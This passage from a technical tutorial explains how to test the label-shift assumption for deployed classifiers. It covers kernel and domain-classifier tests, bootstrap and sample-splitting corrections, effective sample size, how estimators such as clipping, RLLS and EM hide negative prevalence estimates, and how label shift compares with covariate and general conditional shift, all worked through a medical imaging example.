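Cumulative distributions are impractical for images or long feature vectors. One alternative, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), uses a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that measures how similar two cases are. A common kernel equals 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as their features move apart. The MMD compares the average similarity within each sample with the average similarity between the samples. If both samples come from the same distribution, these averages agree apart from sampling error.

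An unweighted MMD test cannot check label shift, because it also detects a change when only the priors differ. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) notes this about its experiments that removed cases of one class, where the tests detected the change through its indirect effect on the inputs. Given enough data, Target A would therefore fail such a test even though it satisfies the mixture condition.

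Lipton and colleagues use the MMD in their check on reweighted source cases. With w for the estimated weight of a source case's class and x′ for a target case, the squared distance is

average of wᵢ wⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) over pairs of source cases
− 2 × average of wᵢ k(xᵢ, x′ⱼ) over pairs of one source and one target case
+ average of k(x′ᵢ, x′ⱼ) over pairs of target cases.

Lipton and colleagues don't give a threshold for this distance, so users have to supply step 4 of the recipe themselves.

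One can also choose the weights that minimize this distance instead of taking them from the confusion matrix. With two classes, the squared distance is a quadratic function of the prevalence, so its minimum has a simple formula. If the kernel for the three-value score is 1 for two equal scores and 0 otherwise, the squared distance is the sum of the squared differences between the proportions. The mixture closest to target B has a prevalence of 0.42 and is at a distance of 0.18 from it, while the distance for target A is zero.

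Kernel methods can be slow. Lipton and colleagues ran a kernel matching method as a baseline for estimating weights and could handle at most about 8,000 cases, because the method inverts a matrix with one row and one column per case, which takes time that grows with the cube of the sample size. Computing the distance with weights that are already known is faster, because it needs only the pairwise similarities, whose number grows with the square of the sample size.

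A second alternative is to train a domain classifier to tell target cases from reweighted source cases. If the mixture condition holds and the weights are right, no classifier can do better than chance. The user trains the domain classifier on one part of the data and measures its accuracy on the rest, because a flexible classifier can memorize its training cases and look accurate even when the two populations are identical.

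In the running example, the best possible domain classifier would distinguish target A from the unweighted source with 56% accuracy, only because the prevalence differs. Reweighting the source to a prevalence of 0.40 would lower that accuracy to 50%. For target B, the best classifier would reach 57% even with the source reweighted to the fitted prevalence of 0.43.

A domain classifier can learn which features have changed, so the user doesn't have to choose a kernel that is sensitive to them. But it needs training data. In *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan address this difficulty for changes in the inputs. They ask how to use the deployed classifier itself to design a test when target cases are far fewer than source cases.

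### Why standard p-values are wrong

Standard two-sample tests assume that nobody adjusted one sample to resemble the other. Fitting the prevalence breaks this assumption because it chooses the value that brings the two samples closest together. The distance is then smaller than it would be at the true prevalence, so a standard threshold is too high and the test misses violations.

Other errors have the opposite effect and increase the distance. The source distributions are estimated from a finite labeled sample, so they are uncertain too, and reweighting usually increases that uncertainty. If the user estimates the weights from separate data, error in the weights also adds to the distance. A test that ignores these errors raises too many false alarms.

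The chi-square test shows how large both effects can be. Suppose the mixture condition holds at a prevalence of 0.40, as in target A, and the user wants a 5% false alarm rate.

| Procedure | Actual false alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Source known exactly, prevalence fitted to the tested cases, one degree of freedom | 5% |
| The same, but with two degrees of freedom, as if nobody had fitted the prevalence | 1.4% |
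| Prevalence fitted to half the target cases, the other half tested with two degrees of freedom | 14% |
| Source proportions estimated from 1,000 labeled cases but treated as exact, 1,000 target cases, one degree of freedom | 21% |
| The same, with 10,000 target cases | 61% |

The last row matters most in practice, because users often have far more unlabeled data than labeled data. As the target sample grows, the test becomes sensitive enough to detect the sampling error in the old source proportions. The user then rejects label shift because the validation set was small.

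Target B still fails the test when the calculation allows for this error. If the source proportions come from 1,000 labeled cases, 200 of them diseased, the statistic falls from 115 to about 46.

### How much is a reweighted sample worth?

Reweighting makes some cases count more than others, so the average depends more heavily on fewer of them. The usual measure of this loss is Kish's effective sample size:

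effective sample size = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²).

The effective sample size equals the number of cases when all weights are equal and is smaller otherwise. With 1,000 source cases at a prevalence of 0.20, the weights for target A are 2 for the 200 diseased cases and 0.75 for the 800 healthy ones. The weights sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to 1,250, so the effective sample size is 1,000²/1,250 = 800. For target B, at a prevalence of 0.43, it is about 750. It would be 500 for a target prevalence of 0.60, as in the power study, and about 250 for 0.90.

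The effective sample size depends only on the weights, not on what the user is measuring. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) gives an example with weights that depend on the input rather than the class. Three shifts had the same effective sample size, but the variance of the result was 0.246 for the shift that put more weight on large scores, 0.114 for the one that put more on small scores, and 0.206 for the one that put more on an input unrelated to the score.

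Rare classes cause a similar problem. If the pneumonia clinic has 10,000 source X-rays and a prevalence of 0.1%, only 10 of them show pneumonia. Reweighting to a prevalence of 6.2% counts each of those 10 X-rays 62 times. The effective sample size is about 2,100, even though everything the clinic knows about pneumonia X-rays comes from 10 patients. The number of labeled cases in each class is therefore worth checking before testing, along with the effective sample size.

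### Simulation, bootstrap and sample splitting

The safest general remedy is to repeat the whole procedure on artificial data that satisfy the mixture condition. The algorithm of Vaz and colleagues does this with smoothed densities, which are impractical for images, but users can draw real cases instead. To make each artificial case for target B, they choose "diseased" with probability 0.43 and "healthy" otherwise, then draw a random source case from that class. They also draw a new labeled source sample, re-estimate the prevalence and weights, and recompute the distance. The same scheme works for a kernel distance or a domain classifier, though retraining a classifier hundreds of times can take a lot of computing time.

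A bootstrap, which redraws cases with replacement from the observed data, needs care in two places, the first of which is the weights. Pournaderi proves, for covariate shift, that a bootstrap that holds the estimated weights fixed generally has the wrong variance. Depending on how the weights were estimated, the test can then raise too many false alarms or too few. Redrawing every sample used to estimate the weights, and recomputing the weights each time, fixes this. For label shift, that means recalculating the confusion matrix and the priors as well.

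The other concerns the null hypothesis, which is that the mixture condition holds. If users redraw cases from target B, the new samples will violate the condition too, so their distances will be about as large as the observed one and the test will almost never reject. Users need to either draw the artificial target from the reweighted source, as above, or subtract the original mismatch from each redrawn mismatch.

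Sample splitting is simpler. It estimates the weights on one part of the target data and tests the fit on the other, so the fit can't hide a mismatch in the tested cases. But as the table shows, an even split raises the false alarm rate to 14% if users treat the estimated prevalence as exact, because the first half's sampling error looks like a mismatch in the second half. Using 900 cases for the estimate and 100 for the test lowers the rate to about 6% but greatly reduces power.

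Thams, Saengkyongam and colleagues (2021) use a related method in *Statistical Testing under Distributional Shifts*. From n observed cases, they draw a smaller sample without repeats, favoring cases with large weights, so that it resembles an ordinary sample from the shifted population. They can then apply any existing test to it. They prove that the test keeps its false alarm rate and power in large samples if the weights are not too variable and the smaller sample grows more slowly than √n. Under further conditions, this also holds for estimated weights. The small sample helps because its sampling error is much larger than the error in the weights.

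This sample is small, since √n is only 100 for 10,000 source cases. Under label shift, the sample can be larger because the weights depend only on the class. Once the user has fixed the target prevalence, they can get an exact sample from the mixture by choosing the class counts at random according to that prevalence and drawing that many cases from each class, until one class runs out. With 200 diseased source cases and a prevalence of 0.43, the diseased cases run out at a sample size of about 460. But if the prevalence is an estimate, its error again matters more as the sample grows.

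Recent research has mostly dealt with related problems. Pournaderi describes a reweighted Kolmogorov test for covariate shift, with a bootstrap threshold because the correct threshold depends on the weights and the score distribution. The test needs some labeled target cases. *WATCH* (2025) also tests covariate shift and notes that a rejection may mean either that the relation between inputs and labels has changed or just that the estimated weights are inaccurate. Vaz and colleagues avoid this ambiguity for label shift by minimizing over all prevalences, which doesn't depend on any one estimate.

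Some recent papers about label shift assume it. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) does so to test claims about the class priors. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) uses labeled target outcomes to check a correction proposed in advance. *Prior shift estimation for positive unlabeled data* (Mielniczuk, Rejchel and Teisseyre, 2026) matches kernel averages much as the MMD test does, but uses the match to estimate the target prior rather than to test the fit.

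### Large and small samples

Even with a correct p-value, the result depends heavily on the sample size. Suppose a few healthy patients in target A move from medium to low scores, so that its proportions become (0.47, 0.23, 0.30). Label shift no longer holds, but the positive rate is still 0.30, so the estimate from positive calls remains correct at 0.40. The maximum-likelihood estimate moves only to 0.39. Lecestre gives theoretical support to earlier observations that maximum-likelihood estimation is robust in this setting. With the source known exactly, the chi-square test would detect the violation 80% of the time with about 17,000 target cases, and almost always with 100,000.

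A much more harmful change can go undetected when the sample is small. In the milder variant, sensitivity falls from 0.60 to 0.35 while prevalence rises to 0.40. Suppose the diseased now fall into the three score levels in proportions (0.30, 0.35, 0.35), which makes the target proportions (0.54, 0.26, 0.20). The prevalence estimate is then 0.20 from positive calls and 0.23 from maximum likelihood, well below the true 0.40. With 200 target cases, the test would miss this violation about three times in four. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 1,000 cases.

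As a rough comparison from medical imaging, the method of Roschewitz and colleagues correctly identified 85% of prevalence shifts with 500 test images and 95% with 1,000. Those shifts were simulated and of particular sizes, so 1,000 images may not be enough to detect a different violation. A threshold set for a single test becomes too lenient if users repeat the test every week.

It helps to report the size of the mismatch and its uncertainty along with the p-value. For the nearly harmless change above, 100,000 cases would put the low share plus six times the medium share at about 1.85, give or take 0.015. This is close to 1.90, even though the difference is highly significant. For the milder variant, 200 cases would give about 2.10, give or take 0.32. That range includes both a perfect fit and a serious violation, so it would be a mistake to call the result a pass.

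The size of the mismatch doesn't measure the error in the prevalence estimate, though. Target B's mismatch is 0.80, four times the milder variant's. But if Target B's true prevalence is 0.60, its estimate from positive calls is exactly right, while the milder variant's is half the true value.

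## What do impossible weights and conflicting prevalence estimates show?

A negative prevalence estimate, or disagreement between two estimates from the same data, can be evidence against label shift even without a formal test of the mixture condition. Both results also have more ordinary causes, however, and several popular estimators never return negative values.

### Why a prevalence estimate can be negative

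The prevalence formula gives a negative number when the positive rate is below the false positive rate (0.10 in the running example) and a number greater than one when the positive rate is above the sensitivity (0.60).

Suppose a clinic runs the classifier on 200 patients and gets 10 positive calls. The positive rate is 0.05, so the estimated prevalence is (0.05 − 0.10) / 0.50 = −0.10. Even if no patient had the disease, we would expect about 20 false positives. Ten is about 2.4 standard errors below that, and the chance of 10 or fewer is 0.8%. If some patients had the disease, the expected number would be higher and a count this low even less likely. The result is therefore fairly strong evidence against label shift.

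One positive call in 20 patients gives the same estimate, −0.10, but this is unremarkable because the classifier would make at most one positive call 39% of the time even if no patient had the disease. An impossible estimate therefore means little until it is compared with its sampling error, which includes uncertainty about the false positive rate. If that rate was estimated from 800 healthy cases in the source data, the clinic's result of 10 positive calls in 200 patients is 2.1 standard errors below it instead of 2.4.

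Negative estimates are common when a class is rare in the target. If the disease is absent, nearly half the estimates will be negative even though label shift holds. At a prevalence of 2%, about 29% of samples of 200 patients will give a negative estimate. With many classes, some are likely to be rare. In street images, Li and colleagues found 389 personal mobility devices among 95,512 objects in Singapore but one among 52,563 in Boston. Matrix inversion could easily return a negative weight for such a class by chance. A user who picks out the most negative of many weights also has to allow for the number of classes.

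### How estimators hide the warning

The clinic's estimate corresponds to importance weights of −0.5 for the diseased and 1.375 for the healthy. A negative weight is unsuitable for training because training would then favor larger errors on diseased cases. Lipton and colleagues therefore replace negative weights with zero. This is reasonable for training, but a user who sees only the final weights may conclude that the disease has disappeared.

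Clipping also leaves priors that no longer sum to one. Users can rescale them or project them to the nearest possible set of priors. If inversion gives three classes priors of (−0.10, 0.30, 0.80), clipping and rescaling gives (0, 0.27, 0.73), and projection gives (0, 0.25, 0.75). Both look like ordinary estimates for a population that lacks one class.

Regularization can hide the problem even more thoroughly, because its estimate need not be at zero. Azizzadenesheli, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, wanted to stabilize the weights when samples are small. Their method, RLLS, estimates θ = w − 1, the amount by which each weight differs from its value under no shift. It minimizes

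‖Cθ − b‖ + Δ‖θ‖,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The entries of C are p(ŷ, y), the shares of all source cases with each combination of predicted and true class. The vector b holds the changes in the predicted-class rates from source to target, and Δ sets the strength of the penalty. The final weights are 1 + λθ, with λ between 0 and 1.

For the clinic's 200 patients and a small Δ, RLLS gives an estimated prevalence of 0.20 − 0.30λ. At λ = 0.5 this is 0.05, which looks normal. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues suggest setting λ to 0 for small target samples and to 1 for larger ones. With 1,000 labeled source cases and an expected shift of length 1, their formula switches at about 165 target cases, ignoring logarithmic factors. One positive call in 20 patients would then give an estimate of 0.20, the source prevalence, while the same rate in 200 patients (10 positive calls) would give −0.10.

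The estimate also depends on the form of the penalty. With the formula above, Δ has no effect on the clinic's estimate until it exceeds about 0.11. Li and colleagues write RLLS with squared lengths, and in that version a penalty of 0.01 changes the estimate from −0.10 to about 0.04. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues avoided squaring the penalty because squaring may shrink large shifts too much. Their printed formula allows negative weights, but Garg and colleagues, in *RLSbench*, restrict the weights to a constraint set, and Li and colleagues mention implementations that require nonnegative weights. Two programs that both implement "RLLS" may therefore handle the same warning differently.

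Maximum likelihood searches only among possible priors, so it never returns a negative one. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, introduced the usual expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm for it. Each round computes

new prior of class y = average over target cases of w(y) f(y | x) / Σ w(y′) f(y′ | x),

where f(y | x) is the classifier's probability for class y, w(y) is the current prior divided by the source prior, and the sum runs over all classes. The fraction is a probability, so its average is always between 0 and 1. Suppose the classifier gives a disease probability of 0.60 for a positive call and 0.10 for a negative one, which match the source frequencies. The prevalence estimate for the 200 patients then falls from 0.20 to 0.125, 0.080 and 0.052, and continues towards zero. A user who stops after five rounds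 will see 0.024.

| Method, for 10 positive calls in 200 | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| Matrix inversion | −0.10 |
| Clipping or projection | 0 |
| RLLS, small Δ, λ = 0.5 | 0.05 |
| RLLS with squared lengths, penalty 0.01 | 0.04 |
| EM, after five rounds | 0.024 |
| EM, at convergence | 0 |

Software often returns only the final estimates. For example, the *classPriorProbs* page in the mclust R documentation describes an EM function that returns a vector of class priors but no measure of fit. Users can still detect a poor fit by calculating the positive rate that the fitted prevalence implies and comparing it with the observed rate. At a fitted prevalence of zero, the implied rate is 0.10, twice the observed 0.05. Saving the raw inverted weights before any clipping also helps.

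### When no possible weights fit

Li and colleagues provide a way to put error bars around the weights without inverting a matrix. Their method takes the following steps:

1. Compute a confidence interval for each entry of C from the labeled source data.
2. Compute a confidence interval for the rate of each predicted class in the target.
3. Keep every set of nonnegative weights that satisfies the confusion-matrix identity for some values inside these intervals.

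They prove that the third step amounts to a list of linear inequalities:

C_low w ≤ q_high, C_high w ≥ q_low, and w ≥ 0.

Here C_low and C_high contain the lower and upper ends of the intervals for C, and q_low and q_high contain those for the predicted-class rates. Each predicted class contributes two inequalities. Standard linear programming can then find the smallest and largest values of each weight within the region.

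If the intervals miss their true values with probabilities that add up to δ, all of them are correct at once with probability at least 1 − δ. Under label shift, the true weights then satisfy every inequality, so the region contains them and cannot be empty. A user who rejects label shift whenever the region is empty therefore has a false alarm rate of at most δ. Both guarantees hold for samples of any size.

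Li and colleagues treat an empty region as a numerical problem, not as evidence that label shift is false. Following the clipping rule, they set the affected weight's interval to [0, 0], so the result looks like an exact estimate that the class is absent.

Li and colleagues show that the region is never empty when the inverted weights are nonnegative, so the test can reject label shift only when matrix inversion gives a negative weight. Even then, the test requires stronger evidence than a single comparison would, because it divides δ among all the intervals and lets each entry of C take its worst value independently of the others. Li and colleagues note that requiring the entries to sum to one could shrink the region, but the constraints would no longer be linear.

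The running example has six intervals. Suppose the source data contain 1,000 cases, 200 of them diseased, and the user divides a δ of 5% equally among them. With 10 positive calls in 200 deployment cases, the region is not empty and allows any prevalence from 0 to about 0.08. If the positive rate stays the same but the sample grows to 50 positive calls in 1,000 cases, the region is empty and the user can reject label shift.

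Target B passes this test because its positive rate of 0.40 is within the permitted range. But the argument about empty regions doesn't require C to be square. Users can give C one row for each score level instead of each predicted class, which makes nine intervals in the running example. With 1,000 source cases and 1,000 target cases in target B's proportions, the region is then empty.

Li and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the label-shift assumption failed. They simulated five classes of points in a plane, each a round cloud with its own center. The target data had different class priors from the source data, and in the version that violated label shift, they also increased the variance of every cloud by 20%. They then built prediction sets meant to contain the true class 90% of the time.

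| Sample size | True weights | Weights from matrix inversion | Confidence region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 87.2% | 86.6% | 91.3% |
| 500 | 87.3% | 87.1% | 91.1% |
| 5,000 | 87.2% | 87.0% | 89.1% |
| 50,000 | 87.3% | 87.0% | 87.8% |
| 100,000 | 87.2% | 87.0% | 87.5% |

The percentages show how often the sets contained the true class in the violated setting. Even the true weights gave too little coverage, because reweighting the classes cannot correct for wider clouds. With small samples, the confidence region was wide enough to make up for the violation, but as the samples grew, it became too narrow to do so. The published results include coverage and set size but not how often the region was empty, so they do not show how well an empty region would detect this kind of violation.

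### Two estimates of the same prevalence

If label shift holds, every consistent estimator (one that approaches the true value as the samples grow) approaches the same priors. A gap between estimates that doesn't close with more data therefore means label shift doesn't hold or at least one estimator isn't consistent.

In Target B, for example, the same patients and scores give two different prevalence estimates, depending on which scores count as positive. If only "high" counts, the estimate is 0.60, as before. If "medium" also counts, the sensitivity becomes 0.90, the false positive rate 0.30 and the positive rate 0.50, so the estimate is (0.50 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.33.

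| Estimator | Target A | Target B | Milder variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff at "high" | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Cutoff at "medium or high" | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Mean score, counted as 0, 1 and 2 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Maximum likelihood on all three levels | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

In the running example, the gap between the two cutoffs is exactly

(1.90 − low share − 6 × medium share) / 3.

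The difference between the prevalence estimates from two cutoffs is zero when the testable equality holds. Comparing the estimates therefore tests the mixture condition in the units that users care about. They can see that the choice of cutoff changes the estimated prevalence by 27 percentage points. With two classes and M score levels, there are M − 1 cutoffs and M − 2 independent differences between their estimates, which is also the number of testable equalities.

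To judge whether the gap is larger than chance would produce, users can estimate its standard error with a bootstrap:

1. Redraw the labeled source cases with replacement, separately within each class.
2. Redraw the target cases with replacement.
3. Recalculate the sensitivities, false positive rates and positive rates, and then both prevalence estimates.
4. Record the difference between the two estimates.
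5. Repeat many times and take the standard deviation of the recorded differences.

The user divides the original gap by this standard deviation. In reasonably large samples, rejecting agreement when the ratio is above 1.96 or below −1.96 gives a 5% false alarm rate. The redrawn target cases may violate the mixture condition, but that doesn't matter here because the procedure uses only the spread of the differences, not their average.

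With 1,000 cases from target B and 1,000 source cases, 200 of which are diseased, the standard error is about 0.045. The gap of 0.27 is almost six times as large. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 diseased source cases, so even unlimited unlabeled data would reduce the standard error only to about 0.041.

The user should compute both estimates from the same redrawn cases, because their errors are correlated and treating them as independent would give a standard error of 0.063 and make the test less sensitive. The estimates should also be raw, because clipping can remove a real difference. If the user compares many cutoffs and reports only the largest gap, the false alarm rate will be too high. The user can avoid this by choosing the comparison in advance or testing all the differences together.

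Some pairs of estimators cannot usefully disagree. If matrix inversion and correctly calibrated maximum likelihood both use only the positive calls, they give the same prevalence whenever the inverted value is between 0 and 1. They agree on target B, for example, even though label shift is false there. Consistent with this, *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* reports experiments in which maximum likelihood performed about as well as matrix inversion when both used the hard confusion matrix. A useful comparison needs estimators that respond to different features of the data, such as estimators that use different cutoffs or classifiers trained in different ways.

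### Other reasons for a disagreement

Maximum likelihood can disagree with matrix inversion because the classifier's probabilities are wrong. Matrix inversion does not require calibrated probabilities. Garg and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood is consistent under label shift if the classifier is calibrated and the confusion matrix of its predicted probabilities is invertible. For several classes, calibration here means that among all source cases that receive the same list of class probabilities, the classes occur in those proportions. They show that checking each class's probability separately is not enough.

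Suppose the running example's classifier is overconfident. It gives a disease probability of 0.90 for a positive call and 0.02 for a negative one, while the true source frequencies are 0.60 and 0.10. On the source data, maximum likelihood still gives a prevalence of 0.195, close to the true 0.20. On target A it gives 0.31, even though label shift holds, while matrix inversion gives the correct 0.40. Garg and colleagues found a similar pattern in an example with two normal distributions, where the error was proportional to both the miscalibration and the size of the shift in priors. A miscalibrated classifier can therefore seem adequate for estimating prevalence until the prevalence changes. Recalibrating it on held-out source data before using maximum likelihood reduces the error.

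Small samples are another common reason. With only 20 target cases in target B's proportions, the standard error of the gap between cutoffs would be about 0.13, and the same gap of 0.27 would be barely significant. Bootstrap standard errors are also less reliable in samples this small. Regularization also adds a gap. On target A, RLLS with λ = 0.5 gives 0.30 instead of 0.40 because it pulls the estimate halfway back to the source prevalence.

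A nearly singular confusion matrix, one that is close to having no inverse, makes these errors much larger. Lipton and colleagues prove an error bound for the weights that grows as the matrix's smallest singular value approaches zero, the value at which the matrix has no inverse. With a sensitivity of 0.15 and a false positive rate of 0.10, for example, an error of one percentage point in the positive rate changes the prevalence estimate by 20 points. With 200 target cases at a true prevalence of 0.40, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.46, so an estimate of −0.10 would not be unusual. When the smallest singular value is below a chosen threshold, the algorithm of Lipton and colleagues sets every weight to 1 instead of estimating the weights, and it may disagree with another estimator for that reason alone.

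Users can check all these explanations with held-out labeled source data. They resample the cases by class to create artificial targets, each with a known prevalence and as many cases as the real target, then run both estimators on them. Label shift holds by construction in these targets, so if gaps as large as the real one are common, miscalibration, sampling error or a poor confusion matrix is enough to explain the disagreement. This check works best when repeated at each of the conflicting prevalence estimates, because miscalibration may have little effect at one prevalence and a large effect at another.

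### Why agreement proves little

In the milder variant, the true prevalence is 0.40, but the four estimates all fall between 0.20 and 0.27, close enough that their agreement might falsely reassure a user. With more data, the gap between estimates at different cutoffs would become statistically significant. But other kinds of drift move all the estimates together, so no gap appears at any sample size.

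A guarantee for an estimator doesn't solve this problem either. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues expect RLLS to perform reasonably after a slight departure from label shift, and they extend their bound on the retrained classifier's excess error to cover such departures. The extension adds 2(1 + λ)d to the bound, where d is the average of |1 − p(x | y) / q(x | y)| over target cases. This term doesn't shrink as the samples grow. If the score is treated as the whole input, d is 0.20 for the milder variant, so the extra term is 0.80 at λ = 1. Their error scale runs only from 0 to 1, so the bound is almost useless here. Users also couldn't calculate d from unlabeled data, because it depends on the target distribution within each class.

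## What does a failed test say about what has changed?

Rejecting the mixture condition can mean that one or more classes changed, that the target contains a class the source lacks, or that the source estimates were wrong from the start.

### Causes of a rejection

Castro and colleagues classify changes in medical images using an extra variable, the patient's real anatomy, which nobody observes directly. A manifestation shift changes how a disease appears in the body, as the milder COVID-19 variants did. An acquisition shift changes how the body is imaged, for instance through a new scanner, protocol or contrast setting. New software that resizes or compresses the images has much the same effect. A population shift changes which patients arrive, and an annotation shift changes how people assign the labels. Manifestation, acquisition and population shifts can all make the mixture condition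 fail. A change in prevalence alone cannot, and neither can an annotation shift alone, because it changes the labels but not the inputs.

New classes are another cause. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls their appearance semantic shift, and *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a new disease in a pandemic. In a two-class problem, a new disease may not appear as a new class. A pneumonia detector has to label patients with the new disease "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", so the disease changes one of the old classes.

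Several causes often act together. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) uses one large collection of retinal photographs as its source and two smaller ones as targets, and lists scanner, prevalence and population as differences between them.

Errors in the source estimates can be systematic as well as random. If developers measured the score distributions on the same cases they used for training, the classes will look better separated than they are, and a larger sample of such cases won't help. *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* notes that sensitivity is especially hard to estimate when diseased cases are rare. Users can check for errors in the source estimates by running the test on a fresh unlabeled batch from the source setting. If that batch fails too, those errors are probably the cause.

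Target B is compatible with several quite different explanations. Each row below reproduces its proportions of (0.50, 0.10, 0.40), apart from rounding.

| What happened | True prevalence | Scores (low, medium, high) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the healthy changed | 0.20 | Healthy now (0.60, 0.05, 0.35) |
| Only the diseased changed | 0.60 | Diseased now (0.37, 0.03, 0.60) |
| New software moved some medium scores to low or high | 0.40 | Diseased now (0.15, 0.13, 0.73), healthy now (0.73, 0.08, 0.18) |
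| Half the patients have a new condition and the rest are healthy | 0 | New condition (0.30, 0, 0.70) |
| The source estimates were wrong | 0.50 | Diseased always (0.20, 0.10, 0.70), healthy always (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) |

Outside knowledge can eliminate some rows. A new condition can explain target B only if at least half the patients have it, and a clinic would probably notice a condition that common. The minimum is half because at least 20% of each old class has a medium score, so if the old classes made up more than half of the target, they alone would supply more than the 10% observed. The possible prevalence also depends heavily on which class the user trusts to be stable. It is at most one third if the diseased have not changed, and at least one half if the healthy have not changed.

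### What the residual shows

The residual is the target distribution minus the best-fitting mixture. For target B the fitted prevalence is 0.43, which gives a mixture of about (0.44, 0.24, 0.31), so the residual is about

(+0.06, −0.14, +0.09).

Of every 100 patients, 14 fewer than expected have medium scores, while 6 more have low scores and 9 more have high ones. (The entries of a residual always sum to zero, apart from rounding.) This gives the user a reason to look for something that makes medium scores rarer.

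A failed test doesn't show which class to examine, because the residual is a difference between two totals. Medium scores could be missing among the diseased, the healthy or both. The first three rows of the table have the same residual but different causes, and a larger target sample would only make the estimate of that residual more precise.

The residual's shape also depends partly on how the user fits the prevalence. Fitting only the positive calls gives a prevalence of 0.60 and a residual of (+0.16, −0.16, 0). The excess of high scores disappears because the prevalence is chosen to match the high scores. Moving the cutoff to "medium or high" gives a prevalence of 0.33 and a residual of (0, −0.13, +0.13), so the low scores match instead. Only the shortage of medium scores appears in all three versions.

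A residual is more useful when the user can split the target data by scanner, hospital, date or age group. If the medium scores are missing only from images taken on one scanner, the user has good reason to suspect that scanner. Roschewitz and colleagues recommend combining shift detection with this kind of recorded information, but point out that it reveals changes only in the recorded attributes.

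### Why covariate shift always fits

After rejecting label shift, a user may be tempted to assume covariate shift instead, since it is the other standard assumption. But unlabeled data cannot refute covariate shift for any target whose inputs all occur in the source. To see why, take any such target distribution q(x) and give each input its old label probabilities p(y | x). The result,

q(x, y) = q(x) p(y | x),

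is a valid distribution of inputs and labels. It matches the observed inputs exactly and satisfies covariate shift by construction. For inputs that never occur in the source, there are no old label probabilities to carry over, so the assumption predicts nothing.

The prevalence under covariate shift is the average of the old disease probabilities over the target cases:

prevalence = average of p(diseased | x) over the target.

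For target A this gives 0.26, as shown in the first section, compared with 0.40 under label shift. The two assumptions also lead to different conclusions about nearly everything else that matters to a clinic.

| Target A | Label shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Probability of disease, low score | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Probability of disease, medium score | 0.50 | 0.27 |
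| Probability of disease, high score | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Sensitivity | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| False positive rate | 0.10 | 0.16 |

Both columns imply exactly the same proportions of low, medium and high scores, so no amount of unlabeled data can show which is right. Tasche (2023), in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, makes the general point that label shift and covariate shift cannot be distinguished without target labels. Unlabeled data can still sometimes rule out label shift, as they do for target B, but they can never rule out covariate shift in favor of label shift.

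That asymmetry is no reason to prefer covariate shift, which would have fitted completely different scores just as well. The covariate-shift assumption gives a prevalence of 0.28 for target B. In the milder variant, where label shift is also false, it gives 0.21 when the true prevalence is 0.40.

Tasche suggests cross-checking the estimate by weighting each source case by q(x) / p(x), the ratio of its input's frequency in the target to its frequency in the source, and then taking the weighted share of diseased cases. In the running example, the weights for target A are 0.79, 1.09 and 1.50, and the result is again 0.26. The two calculations are algebraically the same when the distributions are known, so agreement is not evidence for covariate shift, but a disagreement would reveal an error in estimating the probabilities or the weights.

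Covariate shift is also less robust than label shift when users replace the input with a summary. If label shift holds for images, it holds for any score computed from them. Tasche proved in earlier work that covariate shift for images guarantees covariate shift for the score, whatever the target distribution, only if the score keeps all the information in the image that is relevant to the label. Few real scores keep all of it. The 0.26 therefore depends on the assumption that the score is the entire input, or at least loses nothing relevant.

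### General conditional shift

Other assumptions allow the classes to change, but only in a restricted way. Lang and Liu (2025), in *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift*, assume that

q(x | y) = h(x) p(x | y) for every class y.

The function h measures how much more or less common each input has become, and it has to be the same for all classes. Label shift is the special case in which h(x) = 1 everywhere. With two classes, requiring the same h for both is the "invariant density ratio" condition from the section on what unlabeled data can check.

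Under the assumption, target B has a prevalence of 0.43, and h is about 1.13 for low scores, 0.41 for medium scores and 1.27 for high scores. The score distributions would then have changed to (0.11, 0.12, 0.76) among the diseased and (0.79, 0.08, 0.13) among the healthy.

Lang and Liu prove that the target priors and h are both identifiable, meaning that the labeled source distribution and the unlabeled target distribution determine them uniquely. This requires the class-conditional distributions to be linearly independent and every class to occur in the target. Users don't have to estimate h to classify new cases, because it multiplies every class equally and so cancels from Bayes' rule. They can therefore use the same correction as under label shift, which multiplies each class's old probability by its importance weight and rescales the results.

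Maximum likelihood also gives the right priors under this assumption, even if the user assumes label shift instead. Matrix inversion gives the wrong priors. On target B it gives 0.60 because it uses the old sensitivity, also 0.60, when the assumption implies that the sensitivity is now 0.76.

The cost of this flexibility is that almost nothing remains to test. Suppose the score has M values and there are K classes. Then h has M values, but each class's new proportions must sum to one, which removes K degrees of freedom. The priors add K − 1. The total is M − 1, exactly the number of free target proportions, so no testable equality is left. With two classes, the only remaining check is a pair of inequalities from *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift*. Let R(x) be the probability of input x among the diseased divided by its probability among the healthy. A prevalence strictly between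 0 and 1 fits if and only if

average of R(x) > 1 and average of 1 / R(x) > 1,

with both averages taken over the target. For target B they are about 2.6 and 3.6, so it passes easily. The clinic with 10 positive calls in 200 patients fails, because its average of R is only 0.72, although sampling error could explain a narrow failure.

So it matters whether a common h is plausible. A common h requires each combination of symptoms to become more or less common by the same factor among the sick and the healthy. Lang and Liu motivate this assumption with COVID-19, after which the symptoms of patients with a known disease could differ from before. But a milder disease changes symptoms only among the sick, which violates the assumption. In the milder variant, general conditional shift fits the scores perfectly but gives a prevalence of 0.23, far below the true 0.40.

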